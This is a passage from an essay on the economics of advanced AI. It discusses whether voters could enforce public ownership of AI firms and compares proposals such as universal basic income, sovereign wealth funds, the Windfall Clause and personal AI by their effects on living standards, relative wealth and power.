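Voters would have a strong motive to act. Suppose average income is $800,000 and 99 percent of people get only the $40,000 guarantee. Equal sharing would give them 20 times as much, or ten times as much if it halved output. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent of Americans already favoured forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund. However, people who were satisfied with $40,000 and did not mind others having more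 would have no reason to vote for change, so Step 3 assumes that the strong claim is at least partly false.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that voters could enforce their choice. A newly elected government would have to collect taxes from the owners of the machines, and its police and courts might depend on those owners' AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken voting as a means of control. Voters in the 193 countries without a leading AI developer could not tax one even if their own elections worked perfectly.

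AI could also strengthen voters. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and past statements. This would help people choose a better government, but it would still need to control its security forces to collect the tax. Voters would therefore do better to secure public ownership or enforceable taxes while the state still relies on human workers and soldiers. If they waited too long, inequality could persist alongside superintelligence, and elections might continue without deciding anything important.

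### How the proposals compare

The table assumes that each scheme is large enough to matter and works as designed.

| Proposal | Absolute living standards | Relative wealth | Power over the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | High | Incomes become more equal, but ownership does not | Low: citizens vote only for the government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | High if the government pays out | More equal, through public ownership | Medium if the government answers to voters |
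| Universal basic capital | High unless people sell | More equal unless people sell | Medium: many small votes |
| Windfall Clause | High once profits are extreme | Owners stay far ahead | Low: recipients get no votes |
| Open Global Investment | High for shareholders, uncertain for others | Little change | Low for most people, since votes follow wealth |
| Personal AI for everyone | Better services, but no guarantee of land or energy | Little change | Medium for people who own the hardware, otherwise low |

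Living standards are the easiest to secure because a fixed payment takes up a smaller share of the economy as the economy grows. Paying everyone $40,000 would take 5 percent of a $6 quadrillion economy but only 0.5 percent of one ten times as large. Growth does not reduce the share needed to give the public half of all wealth, or to let it outvote the other shareholders, which requires more than half of the votes.

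Ending poverty may also take only one generous owner, but preventing domination requires restraining every owner who might attempt it. Suppose ten owners could each afford to support everyone, and each decides independently. If each has a 50 percent chance of being generous, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one will pay. But if each has a 10 percent chance of trying to seize power over everyone else, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will try.
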